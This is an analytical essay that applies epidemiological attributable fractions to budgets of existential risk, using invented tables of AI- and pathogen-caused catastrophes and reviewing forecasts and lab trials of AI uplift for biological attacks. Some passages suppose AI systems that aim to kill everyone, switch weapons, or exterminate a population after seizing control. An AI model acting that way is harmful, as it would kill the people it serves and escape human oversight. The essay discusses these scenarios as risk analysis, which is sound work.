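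Chin labels whole categories, not individual pathways, and the pathways in a category often differ, so 9 of the 42 entries in the summary table are "variable". An injury table couldn't add up if a row of deaths had variable intent. The paper uses the dimensions mainly to match risks with safeguards, such as customer checks against deliberate misuse, not to count anything. It gives no probabilities and acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. To turn the scheme into a budget, someone would have to label each pathway separately and estimate its probability. The seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, so a budget would probably have to use only two or three dimensions.

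### How much involvement counts

The 70 percent figure depends on what counts as involvement, and multiple-cause data have no fixed threshold for that. Rudd and colleagues estimated 11.0 million sepsis-related deaths for 2017. The GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators estimated 14.1 million for 2019, even though they found that these deaths had fallen since 1990. They attribute their higher estimates partly to a broader definition. If a certificate gave an infection as the underlying cause but didn't mention sepsis, Rudd and colleagues counted the death only if the certificate also mentioned organ failure. The later study counted all deaths with an infection as the underlying cause.

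Better detection can also raise the figures. Garnett and Miniño note that records named the specific drugs in 81 percent of American overdose deaths in 2014 and 96 percent in 2024. Counts for particular drugs would therefore have tended to rise even if the deaths themselves had not changed.

AI seems likely to become an ordinary laboratory tool, which would make the threshold for involvement matter much more. In a variant of the invented example, the state laboratory behind the 100 accidental releases uses AI to search for papers and draft reports, as every laboratory by then does, and this has no effect on the accident. If any use counts as involvement, AI's total rises from 700 to 800. If the people behind the remaining 200 catastrophes also use AI for paperwork, the total reaches 1,000, which is every catastrophe, even though AI has become no more dangerous.

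Death certificates have a partial safeguard against this. Doctors are supposed to list conditions that contributed to the death, not everything the patient had. The invented table similarly counts AI only if it made some causal difference. But even a literature search that saved a group of terrorists an afternoon of work would count, and investigators or forecasters could easily disagree about cases only slightly more serious.

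Researchers who study antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them, deal with this by publishing two totals. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) did so for the whole world, and *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) extended the estimates. The later paper estimates that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were *associated* with bacterial resistance, meaning that they would not have occurred if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all. Of these, 1.14 million were *attributable* to resistance, meaning that they would not have occurred if the same infections had been treatable with the drugs. The paper forecasts 8.22 million associated deaths and 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050.

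The two calculations for deaths differ only in the last step. In both, the researchers take the deaths from each underlying cause, estimate the fraction that involved sepsis, and break those deaths down by type of infection and then by bacterium. They get the associated total by multiplying the deaths for each bacterium by the proportion in which it was resistant. The attributable total uses a smaller fraction, which also reflects how much more often resistant infections kill than treatable ones.

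A hypothetical hospital shows why the totals are so far apart. Suppose 1,000 patients have resistant infections and 132 of them die, but 100 would have died even if the drugs had worked. Then 132 deaths are associated with resistance and only 32 are attributable to it. I chose these numbers to match the global ratio of about four to one, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the people in the larger total would have died even if their infections had been treatable. Many patients were already very ill, and some infections kill even with the right drug.

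Each total is useful for a different decision. A vaccine that prevented the infections could save people in the larger group, while a new antibiotic that only overcame resistance could save at most the smaller number.

Publishing both totals would also show when a factor's involvement had become too common to be a good guide to its effect. If bacteria everywhere became resistant to a drug that doctors hardly ever used, nearly all deaths from bacterial infection could count as associated with resistance, but the attributable total would barely change. Routine use of AI would affect a risk table in the same way. In the variant, AI is involved in all 1,000 catastrophes, but removing it would still prevent only 700, assuming nothing else took its place.

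## Attributable fractions and why they add to more than 100 percent

The attributable fraction of a factor is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it, all else being equal. In the invented table, AI's attributable fraction is 700 out of 1,000, or 70 percent. Researchers studying real diseases have no such table, so they estimate the fraction by comparing groups of people.

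### Levin's formula

The best-known formula, which Levin published in 1953, requires only the proportion of the population exposed to the factor, *p*, and the relative risk, *RR*. The relative risk is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

If an unexposed person's risk is *r*, an exposed person's risk is *RR* × *r*. The average risk in the whole population is then

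*p* × *RR* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *r* = *r* × (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

With nobody exposed, the average would be *r*, so the exposure adds *r* × *p*(*RR* − 1). Dividing this excess by the average risk cancels *r* and leaves Levin's formula:

attributable fraction = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

Suppose 2,500 of a firm's 10,000 workers handle a solvent that makes a disease five times as likely. One percent of the other 7,500 workers get the disease (75 cases), as do 5 percent of the solvent handlers (125 cases). Without the solvent there would have been 100 cases instead of 200, so the attributable fraction is 50 percent. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.25 × (5 − 1) = 1, and 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

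The solvent handlers had 125 of the 200 cases, or 62.5 percent, but 25 of those 125 would have fallen ill anyway. Deaths associated with antibiotic resistance outnumber deaths attributable to it for a similar reason. A second version of the formula multiplies the 62.5 percent by (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, here four-fifths, which again gives 50 percent. Researchers need this version when they have adjusted the relative risk for other differences between the groups, such as age, because Levin's formula can then give the wrong answer.

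A factor's attributable fraction depends on both how common it is and how much it raises the risk. An exposure that multiplies the risk by 20 but affects one person in a thousand accounts for about 2 percent of cases, while one that doubles the risk but affects half the population accounts for a third.

Nobody can apply Levin's formula directly to existential catastrophes, because there is no group of centuries without AI to compare with a group that had it. Forecasters would have to imagine the comparison. But the definition of the fraction still applies, and so does the reason several fractions can add up to more than 100 percent.

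### Component causes

The usual explanation comes from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who in 1976 proposed a model in which causes work in combination. Earlier definitions considered one cause at a time, as Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020) recount in *Educational note*. A component cause is one of several factors that together are enough to produce an outcome, although none is enough alone.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with a broken hip. Someone injures their head and never fully recovers their balance. Many years later they slip on an icy path with no handrail and break a hip. The old injury, the ice and the missing handrail were all component causes. If each was necessary, either clearing the ice or putting up a handrail would have prevented the fracture, so it counts in full towards the attributable fraction of ice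 and in full towards that of missing handrails.

In Rothman and Greenland's example from poultry farming, birds develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. In both flocks, changing either the genes or the corn would prevent every case, so genes and diet each have an attributable fraction of 100 percent, and the two add to 200 percent. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

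Each of the 400 joint catastrophes needs both a capable AI system and laboratory equipment, just as the birds' yellow shanks need two causes. Observers would probably blame whichever one was scarce. If every violent group had access to capable AI but only a few could get laboratory equipment, they would probably blame the equipment, and in the reverse case they would blame AI.

This also means that a factor's fraction can change when the factor does not. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Suppose companies that make DNA to order started checking every customer, and this stopped all 250 attacks by people using AI. The invented total would fall to 750 catastrophes, and AI would have contributed to 450 of them. AI's attributable fraction would drop from 70 percent to 60, even though no AI system had become safer.

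### Smoking and asbestos

Pearce and Greenland (2022) illustrate the overlap with a hypothetical example. A thousand people have all smoked and worked with asbestos, and 35 of them develop lung cancer over ten years. If they had smoked but not worked with asbestos, 10 would have developed it. If they had worked with asbestos but not smoked, 5 would have, and if they had done neither, 1 would have.

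If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and neither can substitute for the other in causing it, then one case needed neither exposure, nine needed only smoking (10 minus 1), four needed only asbestos (5 minus 1), and the remaining 21 needed both.

| What the case needed | Cases | Prevented by removing smoking | Prevented by removing asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and asbestos | 21 | 21 | 21 |
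| Smoking only | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Asbestos only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 25 |

Removing smoking would prevent 30 of the 35 cases, or 86 percent. Removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71 percent. These fractions add up to 157 percent because both include the 21 joint cases, which make up 60 percent of the total. Counting the joint cases once gives 97 percent, the proportion that removing both exposures would prevent. The published article gives 61 percent for asbestos and a total of 147 percent, but this must be a slip, since 25 out of 35 is 71 percent.

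Smoking and asbestos can jointly cause a cancer even if the exposures happen at different times. Pearce and Greenland note that someone could smoke from age 18 to 20, work with asbestos from 45 to 65, and develop a cancer that needed both. Similarly, an AI system might design a virus years before anyone releases it, and the two would still jointly cause the catastrophe.

Attributable fractions don't always add up to more than 100 percent. With two factors, the sum counts each joint case twice and omits each case that needed neither factor, so it exceeds 100 percent only if there are more joint cases. The hypothetical cohort has 21 joint cases and 1 that needed neither. Real data on asbestos and smoking give sums much closer to 100 percent. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* pools 17 studies. In the cohort studies, which follow people over time, asbestos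 alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 2.72, smoking alone by 6.42 and the two together by 8.90. For people with both exposures, this implies attributable fractions of 69 percent for smoking and 28 percent for asbestos, a total of 97 percent. The case-control studies, which start with patients and look back at their exposures, imply 80 and 35 percent, a total of about 115 percent. The margins of error are wide enough that the true sum could be above or below 100 percent.

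Attributable fractions can also add up to 100 percent when causes act together. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people who each have both exposures. One would fall ill from either exposure alone, and the other falls ill only from the combination. Removing either exposure would save only the second person, so each exposure has an attributable fraction of 50 percent and the two fractions add up to 100 percent. The figures would be the same if each person were sensitive to a different exposure.

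### Large sums and the attempt to avoid them

With more factors, the sums can get much larger. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) adds up the Global Burden of Disease study's 2019 fractions for the European Union, which are fractions of the healthy years of life lost to illness and early death. For ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood, poor diet and high blood pressure each account for 56 percent, high LDL cholesterol for 48, high blood sugar for 29, tobacco for 27 and high body weight for 25. With the smaller factors, the total is 269 percent. That includes −2 percent for alcohol, because the study estimated that removing it would slightly increase heart disease.

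For lung cancer, the text of the paper gives a sum of 133 percent, but the figures in its table add up to 125. Tobacco accounts for 73 percent and workplace hazards for 23. The sum for lung cancer is smaller, probably because one factor dominates and the others overlap less.

The attributable fractions for heart disease have a larger sum partly because many patients have several risk factors and partly because some of those factors cause others. A poor diet can cause a heart attack by raising blood pressure, and that heart attack counts under both diet and blood pressure. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* gives both reasons and adds that the overlap is useful because it leaves more than one way to prevent the same case.

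Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate about whether the fractions from a single statistical model may add to more than 100 percent. It cites Rowe and colleagues, who argue that they may, because several risk factors can contribute to the development of one disease. I think this argument settles the matter for anyone who uses the fractions to measure prevention, since removing either of two risk factors can be enough to prevent the same case.

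Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, argues that forcing causes to sum to 100 percent is a plain error that researchers have kept making for decades after others refuted it. Her main example is a table of the causes of cancer that the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto drew up in 1981 for the US government. Their best estimates attributed 30 percent of cancer deaths to tobacco, 35 percent to diet and perhaps 10 percent to infection. All the estimates together came to 97 percent, so readers could easily think the table divided nearly all cancer deaths among separate causes. Doll and Peto knew that one cancer can have several causes, and they hoped nobody would add the figures together.

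In 1985, Peto published nearly the same table with a new row giving the total as "200 or more". He explained in a footnote that the listed figures came to about 100 by coincidence. The estimates for tobacco and diet had not changed. He expected the total to greatly exceed 200 once scientists knew more about the causes of cancer.

Krieger finds the same problem in County Health Rankings, an American project that assigns 40 percent of health to social and economic factors, 30 to behaviour, 20 to medical care and 10 to the physical environment. A man might smoke because of stress over money and die because he couldn't see a doctor in time. These percentages can't show that changing any one of those things could have saved him.

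She also distinguishes the number of cases a factor causes from the amount of variation it explains. She illustrates this with a 1933 parable by the biologist Lancelot Hogben. In a city under siege, a million children are stunted for lack of vitamins, and four children grow normally because their father, a biochemist, has a private supply. A committee of statisticians finds that diet explains far less than 1 percent of the differences in body weight and concludes that better food would hardly help. In fact, vitamins would help almost every child in the city, but diet explains little of the difference between the children because nearly all of them have the same bad diet.

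AI's contribution could become hard to detect in the same way. If every group with access to a laboratory also had the same AI system, a comparison of successful and failed attacks would show no difference in AI use, however many of the successful ones depended on it. Analysts might then attribute the successes entirely to skill or money. Counting any use of AI as involvement, as in the earlier variant with AI paperwork, would instead overstate AI's role.

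Krieger is right that nothing requires the fractions to add up to 100 percent, but she overstates the point when she says that the sum for different causes must exceed 100 percent. The cohort studies of asbestos are a counterexample if one takes their estimates at face value. Her argument also doesn't rule out splitting each joint case between its causes so that the shares add up to 100 percent, provided one doesn't then present a share as the proportion of cases that removing that cause would prevent.

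She suggests estimating the effect of one change at a time. She cites a study estimating that a 15-dollar minimum wage in New York City would prevent 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. That estimate didn't require dividing all the causes of early death into shares.

### How the Global Burden of Disease study combines factors

Policymakers often want to know what would happen if several risks fell together. The fractions can't simply be added for this, so the researchers combine them with a formula:

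combined fraction = 1 − ∏(1 − PAF).

PAF stands for population attributable fraction, and ∏ means that the terms for all the factors are multiplied together. If removing one factor would prevent 60 percent of cases, 40 percent remain. If a second factor has a fraction of 50 percent, the formula assumes that removing it would prevent half of the remainder, leaving 20 percent. The combined fraction is therefore 80 percent, while the two fractions add to 110 percent. The heart disease figures add to 269 percent, and the formula gives a combined fraction of about 97 percent.

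*Economic Burden of Not Complying with Canadian Food Recommendations in 2018* states that this formula assumes the risk factors are independent and their joint effects are multiplicative, so that two exposures that separately double and triple a risk together multiply it by six. Real risk factors often break these assumptions. Plass and colleagues report that smoking and drinking occur in the same people almost twice as often as they would by chance. *Burden of disease from inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene* uses the formula for diarrhoea but calls independence a likely oversimplification, since teaching people to wash their hands won't do much good where there isn't enough water. The paper keeps the formula for lack of a more suitable method.

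The errors can be small. In the smoking and asbestos example, the formula gives 96 percent for removing both exposures, and the correct answer is 97 percent.

The researchers make a further correction when one risk factor acts through another. High body weight, for instance, damages the heart partly by raising blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol. A mediation factor gives the proportion of the effect that passes through another risk factor, and the researchers reduce body weight's fraction by that proportion before combining it with the others. *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* (Murray, Aravkin and colleagues, 2020) describes this correction as the last of six steps, after choosing which risks to link to which diseases, estimating relative risks, estimating exposures, setting a lowest-risk level for comparison and calculating the separate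 fractions.

Suppose that 60 percent of the effect of body weight passed through blood pressure. Its attributable fraction would then shrink from 25 percent to 10 percent in the combined calculation. Together with the 56 percent for blood pressure, this gives a joint figure of about 60 percent, compared with 67 percent without the correction. The study assumes that all of the harm from drinking too little milk comes through a lack of calcium, so milk adds nothing to the joint figure for the two, although it keeps its own separate fraction.

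### AI at 70 percent and pathogens at 50

The attributable fractions in the invented table need no statistical model, because the cells show directly which runs would remain.

| What is removed | Catastrophes prevented | Attributable fraction | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 700 | 70% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 500 | 50% | 5% |
| Other causes | 200 | 20% | 8% |
| Sum of the three rows | 1,400 | 140% | |
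| AI and pathogens together | 800 | 80% | 2% |

*Invented figures: 1,000 runs out of 10,000 end in existential catastrophe, so the initial risk is 10 percent.*

The extra 40 percentage points are the 400 joint catastrophes. Removing both factors prevents 800 catastrophes and leaves the 200 that needed neither.

The combination formula gives 85 percent for AI and pathogens together, because 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.85. The formula holds only if pathogens would account for half of the catastrophes that remained after removing AI, but only 100 of the 300 remaining catastrophes involve a pathogen. Pathogens are involved in 57 percent of the catastrophes with AI and 33 percent of those without it, so the two factors are not independent. If they were, there would have been 350 joint catastrophes, not 400, and 150 that needed neither factor.

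Correcting for mediation makes the answer worse. AI acts through a pathogen in 400 of its 700 catastrophes, so a mechanical correction would cut its fraction from 70 percent to 30. The formula would then combine that with the 50 percent for pathogens to give 65 percent, well below the true 80. The 300 catastrophes left in AI's fraction don't involve pathogens, so adding the two fractions would be correct. The formula instead treats half of those 300 as if removing pathogens had already prevented them.

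A forecaster can't calculate the joint effect from the 70 and 50 percent figures alone. Removing both factors would prevent 70 percent of catastrophes if every pathogen catastrophe also involved AI, and all of them if the overlap were as small as the figures allow. It would be better to ask forecasters directly how much risk would remain with neither factor, though they might find that world hard to imagine.

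We can infer from the 70 percent figure that removing AI and changing nothing else would cut the total risk from 10 percent to 3 percent. But we can't subtract 70 from 100 and conclude that everything else accounts for only 30 percent of the risk, just as we couldn't with the forecasts that Harford reported.

Rothman and Greenland describe scientists making this mistake in a dispute over cancer. In the 1970s, an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that far less than 40 percent was left for work. The estimate may well have been too high, but this argument couldn't show it, since a worker's cancer might have needed both cigarettes and asbestos and would then count toward both percentages.

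Adding rows to the invented table would raise the sum without using up the remaining 30 percent. A row for the murderous intent behind the 250 attacks by people using AI would have a fraction of at least 25 percent, which would raise the sum from 140 percent to at least 165 percent while the number of catastrophes stayed at 1,000. Careless DNA suppliers could have a row too, and the sum, as Rothman and Greenland write of disease, "has no upper limit".

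## What it means to remove AI from the comparison

An attributable fraction depends on its comparison world, the imagined situation in which the factor is absent or reduced. That world is easy to picture for asbestos, because most people have never worked with it. A century without AI is much harder to picture, and AI's 70 percent in the invented table depends on what that century would be like.

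### The lowest-risk level

Health researchers had this problem with blood pressure. They could compare a smoker with someone who never smoked, but nobody can live with a blood pressure of zero. The Global Burden of Disease researchers therefore use a theoretical minimum, the level of exposure at which the risk would be lowest. This is zero for smoking, and the 2019 round used 110 to 115 for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

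The attributable fraction depends on where researchers set the minimum. Suppose a town had 100 heart deaths, but would have had 70 if nobody's systolic pressure exceeded 130 and 50 if nobody's exceeded 115. The fraction attributable to high blood pressure is 30 percent on the first comparison and 50 percent on the second.

The theoretical minimum doesn't have to be achievable. In 1999, Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the early burden studies, distinguished it from three less ideal levels: one that a population could conceivably reach, one that some population has already reached, and one that a country would reach by adopting every cost-effective measure. Comparison with the theoretical minimum gives the total harm a factor does, while comparison with the other levels gives the part that someone might realistically prevent.

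The lowest-risk level of exposure can also be above zero even when zero is possible. In 2018, the Global Burden of Disease researchers concluded that the safest amount of alcohol was none. Their 2022 estimates put it slightly above zero for many older adults, because light drinking seemed to protect them against some diseases. The same could be true of AI if it prevents some catastrophes as well as causing others.

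### Ord's risk factors and three minimums for AI

Ord's notion of an existential risk factor comes from public health. In *The Precipice*, he models it on the Global Burden of Disease study's risk factors, such as smoking, which cause many different diseases. He measures a factor's contribution to existential risk in the same way:

contribution = Pr(catastrophe | factor at its present level) − Pr(catastrophe | factor at its minimum).

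Dividing this difference by the first probability gives the attributable fraction. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if we knew there would be no such war. A tenth of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 1 in 1,000 his table lists for nuclear war, because a great-power war could also make other hazards worse.

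The minimum for war is clearly no war, but the minimum for AI could be no AI at all, today's systems, or advanced systems with good safeguards. AI's "present level" is also unclear, since AI will change a great deal over the century that the budget covers. The most sensible reading is probably the course that AI development is now on.

A world with no AI is the closest match to a population that never smoked. But it would also lack AI's contributions to medicine, the economy and weapons research, and a forecaster would have to guess how those affect the risk. No government can choose this world, so the comparison is more useful for describing AI's total effect than for making policy.

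Comparing future AI with today's systems is closer to a real decision, such as whether to release a new model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the AI company ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for rebuilding a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the company acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant. Even a large trial of this kind would show only how much Beam adds to what people can already get. If each developer compares its new model with the latest rival, each increase may look small even if the total over several years is large.

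The comparison with safeguarded systems matters most to someone who funds AI safety, because it estimates what their work could achieve. But they have to specify the safeguards, and perfect safeguards would give a much larger fraction than ones a company could adopt next year.

### Experts on AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute published estimates for several of these worlds in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, so 80 percent of the risk in the world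 with capable AI is attributable to that capability.

The experts considered safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate for that scenario was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The abstract of the full study gives the 1.5 and 0.4 percent figures without explaining that they belong to different scenarios, so a reader could conclude that safeguards would avoid 73 percent of the risk instead of the correct 68 percent.

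| World with capable AI | Yearly risk | Comparison world | Yearly risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Baseline | 0.3% | 80% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | Baseline | 0.3% | 76% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | Same AI, with safeguards | 0.4% | 68% |

*Median expert estimates for 2028. The reductions are calculated from the medians.*

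Screening DNA orders hinders attackers who don't use AI as well as those who do, so some of the 68 percent may have nothing to do with AI. The gap between 76 and 68 percent therefore may not equal the part of AI's harm that safeguards can't stop. Screening is also far from universal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the American policy covers only federally funded science.

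The baseline is the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, not a forecast for a world without AI. It includes whatever AI they expected by then, and even some chance that AI would match top virologists. Suppose an expert put that chance at 10 percent (an invented figure). To be consistent, they would have to put the risk at about 0.17 percent if AI doesn't match top virologists, because 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.17 is about 0.3. The attributable fraction would be 89 percent measured against 0.17 percent, instead of 80 percent against 0.3 percent.

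A conditional forecast also differs somewhat from an estimate of an effect. Someone who learns that AI has matched top virologists may raise their forecast partly because they infer that AI is improving quickly in other ways too. An attributable fraction requires a comparison in which only the virology skill changes.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should then have moved towards 1.5 percent. In a later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 77 superforecasters and experts instead gave a median of 0.3 percent for a similar outbreak in 2028. This was a different group answering a slightly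 broader question, so the forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent, but the low median suggests that AI passing the test seemed less alarming once it had happened.

Another estimate gives almost the same fraction. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to model epidemics caused by lone attackers. It concludes that the yearly risk might rise from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent if AI made an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of the other steps in an attack also found significant effects. AI would then account for 83 percent of the risk. But according to the full report, the Forecasting Research Institute helped with a forecasting survey, so the estimate is not fully independent.

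### A trial with a real comparison group

An experiment can test part of this directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without large language models. Participants had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant.

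The comparison world here was an actual group of people who had no language models but did have search engines, videos, a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. The trial therefore measured what the models added for someone who already had all this. It didn't test whether AI could help a person obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the (*RR* − 1)/*RR* formula from the solvent example, about 30 percent of the successes among people with the models would be attributable to the models. That share rises to 62 percent at the top of the range, while at the bottom the models lowered the success rate. The trial was too small to narrow the range because far fewer participants succeeded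 than the researchers had expected. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

The models available to participants included o3, which had matched the virologists. A model could therefore meet the condition the experts had associated with a fivefold increase in risk and still give novices no clear advantage at the core tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that the test result alone would raise the risk so much, though it doesn't refute the 80 percent figure, which concerns an epidemic rather than success in a laboratory.

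The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected more from the models. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Considering a future trial in which 25 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent without it, raised the median only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in skill produces a smaller gain in risk because an attack also needs a motive, materials and a way to release the virus, and because the forecast included accidental releases.

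Later work suggests that newer models could do better. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The models often gave wrong advice at one step that required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as getting this step right, but only 29 began the hands-on work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them succeeded. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

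Language models had already shown larger effects on written tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists another trial that found a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. Both studies used models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so much of the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the null result is weak evidence about the world with AI today, let alone in 2050.

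### When something else would have caused the catastrophe

The running example has so far assumed that all 400 joint catastrophes needed both AI and the pathogen. But an AI system that meant to kill everyone might have had another weapon, and some terrorists might have built the virus without AI. That other weapon and the terrorists' own skill are back-up causes, which would have produced the same outcome if the actual cause had been missing.

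Sander Greenland and James Robins explained in 1988 why back-up causes matter for attributable fractions. They distinguished cases that an exposure helped cause from excess cases, which would not have occurred without it. Ordinary comparisons of exposed and unexposed groups reveal only the excess. If asbestos gives a man cancer just before another exposure would have, asbestos helped cause his case, but it is not an excess case because he would have developed cancer anyway.

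The excess also depends on the period chosen. Suppose an AI-designed virus causes a catastrophe in 2040, and a group working without AI would otherwise have caused one in 2090. In a budget for the whole century, removing AI prevents nothing, because a catastrophe happens either way. But without AI, people would have another 50 years, which could matter enormously to them and would give them time to prevent the later attack.

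In a revised version of the example, the AI system would have succeeded with another weapon in 120 of its 150 pathogen attacks. Of the 250 human attacks, 50 would have succeeded without AI.

| Catastrophes | Runs | Prevented by removing AI | Prevented by removing pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attack, another weapon would have worked | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| AI attack, no other weapon would have worked | 30 | 30 | 30 |
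| Human attack, would have succeeded without AI | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Human attack, needed AI | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AI without a pathogen | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Pathogen without AI | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Other causes | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | 380 |

*Invented figures: runs that end in existential catastrophe, out of 10,000.*

AI still took part in 70 percent of the catastrophes and pathogens in 50 percent, but the fractions attributable to them fall to 65 and 38 percent, respectively. These gaps resemble the one between deaths associated with antibiotic resistance and deaths attributable to it, except that AI and pathogens each helped cause every catastrophe they took part in.

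Even though the two fractions now add up to only 103 percent, 230 catastrophes still count under both AI and pathogens, because removing either one would prevent them. The sum is smaller than before because 170 joint catastrophes now count under only one factor. Removing both factors would still prevent 800 catastrophes.

Pathogens lose much more than AI does because the AI system has other weapons in most of its attacks. A biosecurity agency that stopped the virus in those 120 runs would therefore save nobody in the end. It is hard to judge whether an AI system would have so many alternatives. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, considered nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They thought that human extinction would be very hard to bring about by any of these means,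 and they were especially sceptical about nuclear war. If they are right, the weapons are not interchangeable, and an AI system that lost its best one might fail. The assumption that it could replace a pathogen in 80 percent of attacks would then seem too generous, at least where the aim is to kill everyone.

In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. That comparison treats pandemics and nuclear war as hazards separate from AI, although the report he co-wrote examines AI systems using both.

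The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the issue, disagrees with RAND about how hard it would be to cause human extinction. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI system in permanent control would not need to hurry and could kill the population it controlled with even simple technology. On this view, nearly every weapon has a substitute once people have lost control, and 120 out of 150 could be too low. The two sides are partly discussing different stages, since RAND's doubts apply more while an AI system still needs a weapon to gain control, and the Observatory's argument applies more afterwards. An existential catastrophe also doesn't require everyone to die, so a weapon that could not cause extinction might still be an adequate substitute.

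### When AI also prevents catastrophes

AI could also help people detect outbreaks or develop vaccines faster. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million in government funding. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Suppose AI defences prevent an engineered pandemic in 80 of the 9,000 invented runs that end safely. These 80 runs don't appear in the table of catastrophes. Removing AI would prevent 650 catastrophes but allow those 80, leaving 430 instead of 350. AI's net attributable fraction is therefore 57 percent, not 65.

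Both figures are correct, but they use different comparisons. The net figure compares the actual world with one without AI. The 65 percent figure compares it with one in which AI causes no catastrophes but still prevents the 80, as a perfect set of safeguards might achieve. The risk is 4.3 percent without AI and 3.5 percent with perfectly safe AI, so the theoretical minimum in this example is perfectly safe AI rather than no AI.

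A net figure can also hide large effects in both directions. If AI caused 650 catastrophes and prevented 650 others, its net fraction would be zero, but AI safety could still be important. Someone choosing between safeguards needs to know which ones would also make AI less useful for preventing catastrophes. For instance, restricting biological knowledge in AI models might prevent some attacks but also slow the development of some vaccines.

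### From many deaths to one event

An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so a fraction of 65 percent in a risk budget has to describe someone's judgement, rather than a proportion of recorded cases as in a burden study. In the revised example without AI defences, the judgement is that the risk would fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent if there were no AI.

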